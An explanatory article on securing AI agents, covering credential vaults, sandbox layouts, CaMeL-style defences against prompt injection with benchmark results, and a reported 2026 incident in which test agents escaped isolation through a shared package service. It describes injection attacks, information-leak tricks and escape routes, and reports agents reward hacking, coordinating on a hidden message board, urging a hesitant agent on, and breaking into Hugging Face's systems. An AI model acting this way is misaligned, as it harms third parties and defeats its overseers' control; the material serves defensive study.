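The vault does not check who is using it, and Anthropic warns that anyone with an API key for the same workspace can name any vault in it when starting a session. hi120ki describes an employee, Bob, who names Alice's vault and then reads her Notion pages through the agent. This makes the agent a confused deputy without anyone stealing a token or planting text. The application should choose the vault based on the user's login, as it should with customer numbers in a database. hi120ki has published an open-source interface that does this, and recommends that only administrators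 have access to Anthropic's console.

Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable and cannot use an MCP proxy. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature, added in June, that gives these programs a placeholder in the sandbox variable instead of the real key. The program sends the placeholder in its web request, and a proxy at the edge of the network replaces it with the real key only if the customer has approved the destination domain. An injected command that printed the variable, as in the attack on the Claude Code GitHub Action, would reveal only the placeholder.

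### What a test from inside the sandbox found

In April 2026, Pluto Security tested the public beta by running commands inside the sandbox. It found no way for code there to read vault secrets, and called this the platform's strongest security property. Code that ignored the proxy variables still could not get past the network limits. The cloud machine's metadata service, which exposed credentials in AgentCore, did not respond.

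The protection covered only what customers put in the vault. The agent could see ordinary environment variables, mounted files and its system prompt, so a key stored in any of these was exposed. One variable contained a token that the sandbox used to identify itself to the network proxy. Code could not forge this token, and the proxy rejected it when the testers tried it from another container. But anyone could decode it, and it listed the customer's organisation number, the session number and every host the sandbox could contact, including six Anthropic hosts that the testers had not approved.

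The default settings were also loose. A new agent had all eight built-in tools, used them without asking for approval, and could contact almost any address on the internet. Code in such a sandbox could send out every project file, though it could not steal a vault token. For production, Anthropic's documentation recommends an explicit list of allowed hosts, which developers have to set up themselves.

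### Four layouts

Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, compare four ways of arranging an agent's parts. They wrote the article for Vercel, which sells the sandboxes they recommend for generated code and the hosting they recommend for the harness. They give no figures for their claim that most agents run generated code with full access to secrets. Readers can check their reasoning about the layouts without relying on Vercel, and it agrees with what Anthropic learned from the first version of Managed Agents.

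With **no boundaries**, the harness, its secrets, the files and the generated code share one machine and one set of permissions. The harness may prompt a person to confirm an action, but nothing restricts a tool once it runs. Ubl and Arora consider this the usual arrangement because coding agents' sandboxes are often off by default.

With a **proxy only**, everything runs together except the secrets, which an outside proxy holds as a credential broker. Developers can add the proxy without restructuring the application. As with credential brokers generally, code can't copy a key but can still misuse it.

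A separate sandbox keeps the generated code on a different machine from the harness and its secrets. Putting both in a single sandbox would protect the rest of the company's systems, but the generated code could still steal the harness's credentials, as it could in Anthropic's first version.

A separate sandbox and a proxy also let generated code use selected outside services without holding their keys. Vercel's proxy inserts its own credential into each request, overwriting any that the code put in the same place. This could have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork, which relied on the attacker's own API key.

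Separation also suits the two workloads, because a harness spends most of its time waiting for the model, while generated programs are short and unpredictable. Ubl and Arora say few developers have adopted sandboxes on desktops because some programs do not work in them. A cloud sandbox can avoid much of this problem because the developer can choose a machine that suits the code.

### Ten resources under each layout

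Suppose the shop asks an agent to fix the program that produces its returns report, and an attacker's text leads the agent to write hostile code. The table shows what that code could do with ten resources. "Read" means the code can obtain the contents, and "use" means it can make requests with a credential it cannot see.

The example assumes that the proxy holds every key in the proxy-only layout. In the layout with both protections, the proxy adds only the code-hosting and database tokens to requests from the sandbox. The separate sandboxes contain no credentials and cannot contact the metadata service.

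| Resource | No boundaries | Proxy only | Separate sandbox | Separate sandbox and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project files given to the agent | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Ordinary environment variables set for the code | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Key for the model provider | Read | Use | Neither | Neither |
| Token for the code-hosting service | Read | Use | Neither | Use |
| Token for the returns database | Read | Use | Neither | Use |
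| Records in the returns database | Read | Read | Neither | Read |
| Session log | Read | Read | Neither | Neither |
| Harness's permission settings | Read | Read | Neither | Neither |
| Other projects on the same machine | Read | Read | Neither | Neither |
| Cloud role's credentials from the metadata service | Read | Read | Neither | Neither |

With the proxy alone, the code can still reach all ten resources, although it can no longer copy three of the keys. It could probably also change the log and the permission settings, since it shares a machine with them. In a separate sandbox, it can reach only two resources.

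Adding the proxy to the separate sandbox increases the reach to five. Ubl and Arora call this layout the strongest. That is right for code that needs outside services, because the alternative is to put the tokens in the sandbox. Code that only draws a chart from a file is safer without the proxy. If the code needs the database, the shop can give the proxy a token that only permits reading the returns table, so hostile code cannot change the records or see customers' payment details.

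The table covers only what the code can do directly. In all four layouts, a hijacked model can also call tools through the harness. If one of those tools issues refunds, moving the code to another machine does not prevent a false refund.

### OpenAI's version of the split

OpenAI's documentation for its agent toolkit says that running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes, but recommends keeping the two separate so that approvals, billing and recovery stay on trusted machines. OpenAI's hosted service also separates them. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta on 10 September, in which OpenAI runs the harness and the developer chooses where the agent's code runs.

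An agent can run without a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, it then has no built-in shell or workspace files, but it can still call remote MCP servers and functions in the developer's application. Leaving out the sandbox removes the problem of hostile generated code for an agent that only answers questions using a few services.

Developers can also connect their own sandbox. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that a program called the executor runs inside it, opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI, and carries out the harness's commands. The executor needs an environment key to register. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that "agent-generated code can read the environment key", but adds that this key can only be used to connect environments. Starting a session, calling the model or opening a vault requires a separate application key, which the developer must keep outside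 the sandbox.

A thief with the environment key therefore could not start new sessions, which is what Anthropic feared a thief could do with its old tokens. But this protection still depends on the key's narrow permissions. It works only if OpenAI is right that a thief could do no harm by connecting an environment, and a false environment might, for example, return false results to the agent. Anthropic's sandbox also contained a token for identifying itself to the network proxy. A sandbox usually needs some way to prove which session it belongs to, so the practical rule is to remove every credential that can be removed and limit the permissions of the rest.

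For other services, OpenAI offers a vault with placeholders much like Anthropic's. The customer sets one list of hosts that the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive the secret. The placeholder works only when a program sends it unchanged in an encrypted web request, so it fails if the program has to compute something from the secret, as when signing requests to Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI advises keeping such a secret in the application and giving the agent a function that performs the operation.

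When a customer replaces a key in Anthropic's vault, running sessions use the new key on their next call, but with OpenAI's vault, a sandbox that is already running keeps the old key until the customer starts a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel it with the service that issued it, so someone who has already stolen the key could still use it.

The sandboxes that OpenAI hosts, like Anthropic's, allow outgoing connections by default.

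### When the customer runs the service

Some companies do not want an outside provider to hold their credentials or session logs. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta on 12 November in which customers run the harness, sandboxes, credential storage and session database themselves. The model still runs elsewhere, so prompts leave the customer's network. The harness and sandbox remain separate in this version.

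The customer then has to maintain that separation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, points out that customers enforce the list of permitted hosts in their own firewall, and that the proxy protects credentials only for MCP tools and "supported API calls". Any other service the agent uses needs a separate check. Customers who host only the sandbox have a similar task. Anthropic says they can use placeholders by running their own proxy to swap in the real secrets.

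### What an agent needs to know about its setting

An agent needs some knowledge of its environment to work well. When a command fails, it helps the agent to know whether a package is missing, a network rule blocked the request, or the container stopped. After a crash, the agent has to know which steps it completed, or it might send the same refund twice.

The agent could find this out by reading files and variables directly, but that often returns far more than the answer. The coding assistant that leaked live passwords in November had only been looking for its configuration file. Direct access can also let the agent change what it reads, such as a log file.

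`getEvents()` gives access only to a session's events, which the caller selects by their position in the log. The caller can continue from where it last stopped, go back a few events to see what led to a failure, or reread the relevant part before taking an action. It cannot use the call to list variables, open files or alter an event. The harness can also shorten or reorganise the events before passing them to the model.

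The full log also lets the agent recover details lost from its context window. In a long task, the harness eventually has to summarise or drop older text, and nobody can be sure which details the agent will need later. Because the log is stored outside both the context window and the sandbox, the harness can retrieve a dropped detail even if the sandbox is gone.

Other calls and error messages can provide more specific information. In Anthropic's design, a dead container appears to Claude as a failed tool call. OpenAI's service reports whether a sandbox is being set up, is connected or has failed, and includes an error message if it has failed. When Pluto Security tried to contact a forbidden host from Anthropic's sandbox, the proxy replied that the host was not allowed, which is enough information for an agent to stop retrying and ask for access. The readable token in the same sandbox listed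 every permitted host, which would help an attacker choose where to send data. Pluto recommends replacing the token with one that has no readable contents.

Even a narrow `getEvents()` call can return something harmful, because the log contains whatever the tools returned, which may include a password that a command printed or a planted instruction. Anthropic's service also has an optional process called Dreaming, which reviews past sessions and updates the agent's memory, so planted text in an old log might influence later sessions unless something filters it out.

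The log can also lack what an investigator needs, because it records each tool call and its result but not everything that happened inside the sandbox. In hi120ki's example, an agent installs a malicious package with a name similar to the one it wanted. The log would show the installation command, but not the hidden process that the package started or the files that process opened. Customers cannot install their own process monitor in Anthropic's hosted sandbox, though they can on machines they run themselves. Customers can also delete a session's log completely, so Pluto advises companies that rely on these logs to archive old sessions and restrict who can delete them.

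## How CaMeL stops queried data from choosing the agent's actions

A separate sandbox keeps generated code away from the harness and its keys, but the model still reads the data in the same context as its task, so planted text can mislead it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by having one model plan the whole task from the user's request before any model reads the data.

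### Two models and a controller

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from untrusted sources. The *quarantined* model reads that text and has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, passes work between them and stores any untrusted text under a variable name.

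If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. It shows the summary to the user when the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2. The privileged model receives the variable names but not their contents. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model processes it, and that model can't delete anything.

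As an exception, Willison allowed the controller to pass on an answer it can verify is from a fixed set of categories, because such an answer cannot contain an instruction. Even so, he called the solution "pretty bad", since it is complicated to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text through would defeat its protection.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduces CaMeL, identifies a further gap. The quarantined model can't choose an action, but it supplies values that the actions use. If the user wants to email a document to an address in a file, the quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the file can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025)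 accepts this criticism and considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't simply add more AI.

### How CaMeL runs a request

1. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code in the harness, runs the program and calls the tools.
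3. When the program needs a value from free text, it asks the quarantined model for an answer of a given type, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planner doesn't see it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. A policy is a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain.

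CaMeL's tags are called capabilities, but they record facts about a piece of data for a policy to use, rather than granting access as Hardy's capabilities do.

CaMeL uses Python because language models already write it well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that some of Python's features make programs hard to analyse before they run, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

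The split also helps with privacy, because the company that provides the planner receives the request but not the tools' results. Extracting values is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model might be enough, and the user could run it on their own computer.

### An email to an address in the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that his address and the document's name are in the notes. The planner might write:

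```python
notes = get_meeting_notes("latest")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

If no one has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model returns Bob's address and the title of a price list. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the notes. It then fetches the price list, which carries a tag listing who may read it. Before the last line runs, the email policy checks whether the recipient is on that list. If Bob is, the email goes out. If he isn't, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

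Now suppose someone has added a sentence to the notes telling the agent to forward every file in the drive to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read this sentence alongside the user's request and might obey it. In CaMeL, the program already exists, and it sends one document once. The quarantined model may follow the planted sentence, but it can only return an address and a title.

The address it returns could be the attacker's. That address has the right format, so the program continues to the last line, where the interpreter checks the policy. The attacker is not among the document's permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. The source tags alone would not catch this, because Bob's real address and the false one both come from the notes. The policy works because it compares the address with a list that the attacker can't edit.

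| What the notes contain | Ordinary agent | Two models without policies | CaMeL with the email policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's real address | Sends Bob the document | Sends Bob the document | Sends it if Bob may read it |
| An order to forward every file | May forward every file | Sends one document, perhaps to the wrong address | Sends one document, only to a permitted reader |
| A false address for Bob | Sends the attacker the document | Sends the attacker the document | Blocks the email or asks the user |
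| The title of the wrong document, which Bob may read | Sends the wrong document | Sends the wrong document | Sends the wrong document |

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the plan's protection as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may affect which of the planned branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The policies restrict which values the planned calls may use.

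This protection holds even if an attacker controls everything the quarantined model returns, and it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. For actions that the policies cover, CaMeL could therefore serve as the "reliable means of validation" that Meta's Rule of Two allows in place of human approval.

CaMeL has to trust the user's request. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the planner treats it as part of the task, and instructions planted in that text can shape the program the planner writes. Separating the two models would not have protected the employee in Anthropic's exercise who pasted a prepared prompt into Claude Code, although a policy might still have stopped the credentials from being sent out.

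### Fewer completed tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark that simulates an agent's tools, has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, Slack and travel. Three groups have rerun CaMeL on all or part of AgentDojo to compare it with their own systems. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, used GPT-5 and also tested an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times with CaMeL's policies off and three times with them on.

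| Rerun | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley and colleagues, all tasks | No defence | 80.1% |
| | CaMeL, up to ten attempts at the program | 71.0% |
| | CaMeL, one attempt | 64.6% |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | CaMeL | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% |
| | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% |

Switching on the policies cut the completion rate in the banking results almost in half, which explains part of the spread. The set-ups differ too much to explain all of it. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, though a second model's rate also fell to 37.5%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which is more accurate for CaMeL without its policies than with them.

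Some of the tasks that an agent can no longer complete with CaMeL are hard to distinguish from attacks. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file, so text from the file has to determine the payment. A policy that forbids this to prevent theft also blocks the legitimate payment.

The security results are much better. None of the 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* comparison succeeded against CaMeL. In the banking tests, the policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, while five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off. Garby and colleagues also found that in about two thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the task's plan would never contain. The plan is generally enough to stop those attacks, and the policies matter for the rest.

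These figures are less informative about the newest models. On a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model, so the benchmark's fixed attacks may be too weak to show what CaMeL adds.

CaMeL also makes more work for developers. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out its structure, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for a result it hasn't seen. Developers therefore have to document the format of every tool's output. If a program fails, CaMeL by default asks the planner for another, up to ten times. Retrying raised the completion rate in the GPT-5 test, but a new program can repeat actions that the failed one already took, such as sending a payment.

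CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so these reductions come from planning in advance.

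### False content and hidden signals

If Bob is allowed to read the document, no policy can detect that the notes name the wrong one. The same problem appears when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on similar principles, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The CaMeL paper reports the same case from its own tests and places it outside the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

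A planner can also give untrusted text too much power by writing a very general program. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. In a few runs with the policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's text could determine which tool the agent called. This satisfies the definition of control-flow integrity because every branch was in the plan, but an attacker who controlled the text could still choose among nearly all the agent's powers.

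Information can also leak without any value passing directly to an attacker. Suppose a policy forbids the agent to reveal a bank balance. CaMeL blocks an email that the program sends only when the balance is high, because the arrival of the email would reveal the balance. Garby and colleagues show how a program can get around this. In a simplified form of their example, the program works as follows:

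1. It sets a variable called "rich" to true.
2. If the balance is low, it changes the variable to false.
3. If the variable is still true, it sends an email.

When the balance is high, the change in the second step never happens, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as depending on the balance. The email then goes out and reveals the secret. An attacker who can only plant text in data can't add these lines to the program, so the leak can happen only if the planner writes similar code by accident or a stranger's text gets into the request.

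CaMeL's retry loop creates another leak because it runs outside the interpreter that tracks the data. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal one bit of that secret. Repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string could make the interpreter treat it as trusted.

To rule out such mistakes, Randori uses its own interpreter, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The interpreter is proven to prevent secrets from affecting what an outside observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. To avoid retrying on real accounts, Randori tests its program with simulated tools until it works, then runs it once.

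### Policies that someone has to write

The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is still not solved, partly because users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, and says he still struggles with Amazon's permission system after two decades in application security. If the interpreter instead asks the user about every doubtful call, the user may start approving everything.

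Randori's planner can make some of these decisions itself. While writing the program, it can *endorse* a particular flow of untrusted data, such as a payment amount taken from a file the user named. The attacker cannot influence that choice, because the planner has not read the file. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, although Randori enforces only some of those policies. With two other models, removing the ability to endorse lowered the completion rate by 10 to 13 percentage points, but it also blocked the attack that had succeeded twice. Randori's security therefore depends partly on the planner's judgement about what to endorse.

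CaMeL also checks its policies against only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after someone approves. If its plan leaves out the approval, the agent might analyse an alert for a long time before a policy blocks the disconnection. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the planner's program into a map of its possible paths and checks every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and can add the missing step.

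This method can enforce rules about a whole task, for instance that the agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. It has to treat loops conservatively because it can't determine how many times they will repeat, so it may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a document, can still only be checked when the program runs.

### Tasks the agent cannot plan in advance

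The online shop's question about why returns rose in March is difficult for CaMeL. An ordinary agent could count returns by product, notice an unusual number for one jacket, and then decide to check its sizes or its supplier. CaMeL's planner has to write each of these steps into a program before any data shows which product is involved. The program can find the most-returned product and query its details, but it can't investigate an unexpected result in a way the planner didn't include.

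Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failed tasks had this cause. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the dates in the request and returned data for nearby dates. The program had no step to detect the substitution, so it continued with the wrong data.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests the limits of advance planning for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the contents of the next screen can't be known in advance, the planner writes branches for the likely possibilities, such as a cookie banner, a login page or a browser that is already open. A quarantined vision model then checks which one applies. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

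On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Small open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because they relied on a stronger planner. Keeping 57% is too little for most users, but more than one might expect given that the planner never sees the screen.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call *branch steering*. An advertisement contains a fake cookie banner, and the plan already includes a step that closes cookie banners. The vision model finds the fake one, the agent clicks it, and the browser opens the attacker's site, all without the attacker adding anything to the plan. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click, unlike an email, has no fixed meaning. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model to confirm the result, but also designed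 attacks that exploit weaknesses in both checks.

### When one agent instructs another

Many systems now have one agent that divides a task among several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail in such a system even if every agent uses it. They asked a lead agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The lead agent could delegate to one agent that queried a database and another that sent Slack messages and emails. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

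The database agent and the lead agent both followed their original programs. But the lead agent's program inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner read the instruction and wrote a program that sent the email as well as the Slack message.

This problem extends beyond one prompt. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results to one another as instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which can't depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't read. The interpreter enforces this separation and keeps the tags on the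 data as it moves.

On a modified version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's extra restriction lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL builds on CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same leak through untaken branches, but it doesn't retry failed programs.

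### A separate context for each application

Few agents in use separate data even to this extent. Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source assistants in May 2026 and found no deliberate isolation between tools within the model's context. Each tool's output joined the same text and could influence every later tool call. They contrast this with operating systems, where programs normally can't read each other's memory and exchange data only through explicit channels. An agent could similarly give each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs.

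*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole applications. Assistants such as ChatGPT can load several third-party apps into one context, where a malicious ride-booking app could contain instructions for the model to inflate a competitor's prices. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and memory in a separate process. A central hub chooses an app for the user's request and passes it only the data it needs, with the user's permission.

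If an email app needs a file from a cloud drive, it requests file access from the hub. The hub supplies the request format, and ordinary code at both ends drops any message that doesn't fit. The user must also approve the exchange. To help them decide, the hub compares the exchange with its own plan for the task and warns them if it looks unexpected. Dates and numbers are easy to check automatically, but free text can still carry an instruction, so for free text the design relies on the user or on permissions they set earlier.

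IsolateGPT completed the same test requests as a version without isolation. Isolation added less than 30% to the time taken for about three quarters of the requests. IsolateGPT blocked the attacks the researchers tried from one app on another, but it doesn't protect an app from its own data. An attacker can still use a malicious email to take over the email app and misuse whatever that app can do. CaMeL would keep the email's text away from the planner even inside a single app.

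### GAAP and permission to share

Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) to protect private data even if an attacker controls the model. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't trust the planner or the user's prompt. It also treats the model's provider as an outside party that may see private data only with the user's permission.

GAAP keeps details such as the user's date of birth in a database that the model can't read. The model knows only the names of the entries. For a request to check in for a flight, GAAP works as follows:

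1. The model writes a program that refers to "date of birth" and "airline rewards number" by name.
2. GAAP analyses the program to find which private data could reach each outside service.
3. Before the program contacts the airline, GAAP looks up whether the user has allowed the airline to receive each item. If there is no record, it asks the user and usually saves the answer.
4. GAAP makes the call and records in a log what the airline received.

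GAAP needs the log because a service can return data it received earlier. If the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a colleague, GAAP uses the log to determine that the confirmation may contain the passport number, then checks whether the colleague is allowed to receive it. CaMeL's tags, by contrast, last for only one task. GAAP also uses descriptions of what each tool can return (for example, an airline never sends back a password), so that it doesn't have to treat every reply as containing all the data the service holds. The researchers wrote descriptions for ten MCP servers and hope that an open-source community will write and check the rest. A mistaken description could cause GAAP to miss a leak.

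GAAP's evaluation used 20 tasks with three planted attacks. The first told the agent to add the user's Social Security number to every tool call, the second to add their phone number to emails, and the third to replace the phone number with the Social Security number. An undefended agent leaked the data in 75% of the tasks under the first attack and in every applicable task under the other two. GAAP prevented all the leaks. An agent with a second model as a judge leaked the data in 15% of the tasks under the first attack and failed to stop the third, though that attack applied to only two tasks.

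GAAP completed 76% of these tasks, compared with 81% for the undefended agent. On AgentDojo it completed 64.6%, the same as CaMeL with one attempt. It took 13% longer than the undefended agent, but its model calls cost $0.52 for the whole set instead of $0.67, because it didn't resend a growing context at every step.

GAAP can also handle some tasks that CaMeL can't plan. If the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a file, GAAP asks for permission to show the file to the model, which then writes a new program. GAAP keeps tracking the file's data through that program. However, the file may contain planted instructions, and GAAP protects only data confidentiality. A hijacked agent could still delete files or book the wrong flight if doing so didn't reveal anything private.

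Over the 20 tasks, GAAP interrupted the user with questions 39 times, or 58 times if it discarded the answers after each task. The number should fall as GAAP saves more answers, but a new user has no saved answers, and Stanley and colleagues offer no default permissions because people differ in what they want to share. If a user tires of the questions and approves sending a Social Security number to a restaurant, GAAP will treat that as a valid permission and apply it again next time without asking.

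## How OpenAI's test sandboxes failed through a shared package service

CaMeL and GAAP are designed for cases where an attacker has planted text for the agent to read. In July 2026, with no attacker involved, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But all the agents could contact one internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages, reach the internet and enter Hugging Face's systems.

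### The intended design

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes a research platform that gave each training or test run its own container. An agent in the container could have a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages (ready-made software). OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately, and the rules varied by task.

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from the public sites programmers usually use and stores them for later users. The containers could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet. This arrangement reduced direct connections to the outside and made installations more reliable. Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated".

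The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from doing such work. The sandbox therefore had to contain agents that were skilled at finding weaknesses and had been told to look for them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

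### From a note to a break-in

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from the agents makes the service unavailable; OpenAI rebuilds it, removes the shared credential from new runs and blocks the known flaws |
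| 8 July | Agents in new tests reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in public data and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert prompts an investigation |
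| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and then tells the public |

OpenAI confirms that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud platform, without breaching Modal itself. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack. Most failed, but an agent that can make thousands of attempts needs only a few to succeed.

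OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not realise that agents were communicating on a large scale.

### Why separate containers were not separate

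In OpenAI's design, three connections determined the reach of each sandbox:

1. The sandbox could contact the package service.
2. The package service could store files and fetch material from the internet.
3. Other sandboxes could read what the service had stored.

A sandbox could therefore reach the internet and every other sandbox that used the service. The service could have limited this access by accepting only requests for approved packages, but it accepted much more.

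On 9 July, an agent gained control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to contact. Stronger container isolation would not have closed that route.

The shared credential let agents write to the service as well as download from it, so they could set up the first message board without exploiting any flaw. In June, agents also used the credential as a starting point for gaining administrator access. Sharing one credential across many runs also makes it harder to tell which run made a request, or to cut off one run without affecting the others.

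After the credential was removed, the agents soon found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service, one that required no login. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they explain that Artifactory does not isolate one user's activity from another's. They found that agents could notice what others were installing even before any of them tried to communicate.

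A package cache saves time by reusing one user's downloads for the next user, which conflicts with keeping users apart. OpenAI could have given each run its own cache, or provided a fixed set of approved packages that no agent could add to. Separate caches require more storage and more downloads, while a fixed set prevents agents from installing any package outside it.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board let agents continue one another's work and changed what they were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the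 first agent continued. This works much like prompt injection, except that the instruction comes from a fellow agent instead of an attacker. Some agents refused to take part, but too few to stop the others.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend.

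The hardest tasks drove much of this behaviour. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may be impossible, since a weakness in a program does not always allow a working attack. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. An agent that rarely gives up and has no accepted way to report a broken task will spend its remaining effort on whatever else it can reach.

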